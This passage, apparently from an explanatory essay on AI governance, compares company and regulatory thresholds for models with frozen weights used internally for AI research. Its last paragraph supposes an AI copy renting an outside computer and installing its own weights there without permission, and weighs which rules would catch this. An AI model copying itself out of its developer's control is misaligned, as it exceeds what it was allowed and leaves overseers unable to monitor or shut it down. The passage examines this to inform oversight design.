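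The company thresholds apply most directly to the design process. All of them can apply to a model with frozen weights, because such a model can still do a researcher's job. OpenAI's framework also covers AI agents that the company uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability, and Google DeepMind's extends its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the research thresholds. The main argument for a threshold based on ability is that it can apply months before there is a successor to inspect.

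Ability can also change while the weights stay the same. In the six months of the example, the staff might give the copies better tools and a shared memory. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements in training and in getting better performance from a model. The better tools could trigger a new assessment under the second condition, though probably not under the first.

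Suppose one copy rents a computer outside the company and installs its own weights there without permission. The design still hasn't changed, so the outcome under the rule against evolution and EASA's distinction would be the same as before. The AI research thresholds might not be relevant either, since the copy could be a mediocre researcher. The Beijing statement would forbid the copy because nobody approved it. A company that relied on research thresholds alone would need a separate limit on self-copying, with its own tests and plan for shutting the copies down.
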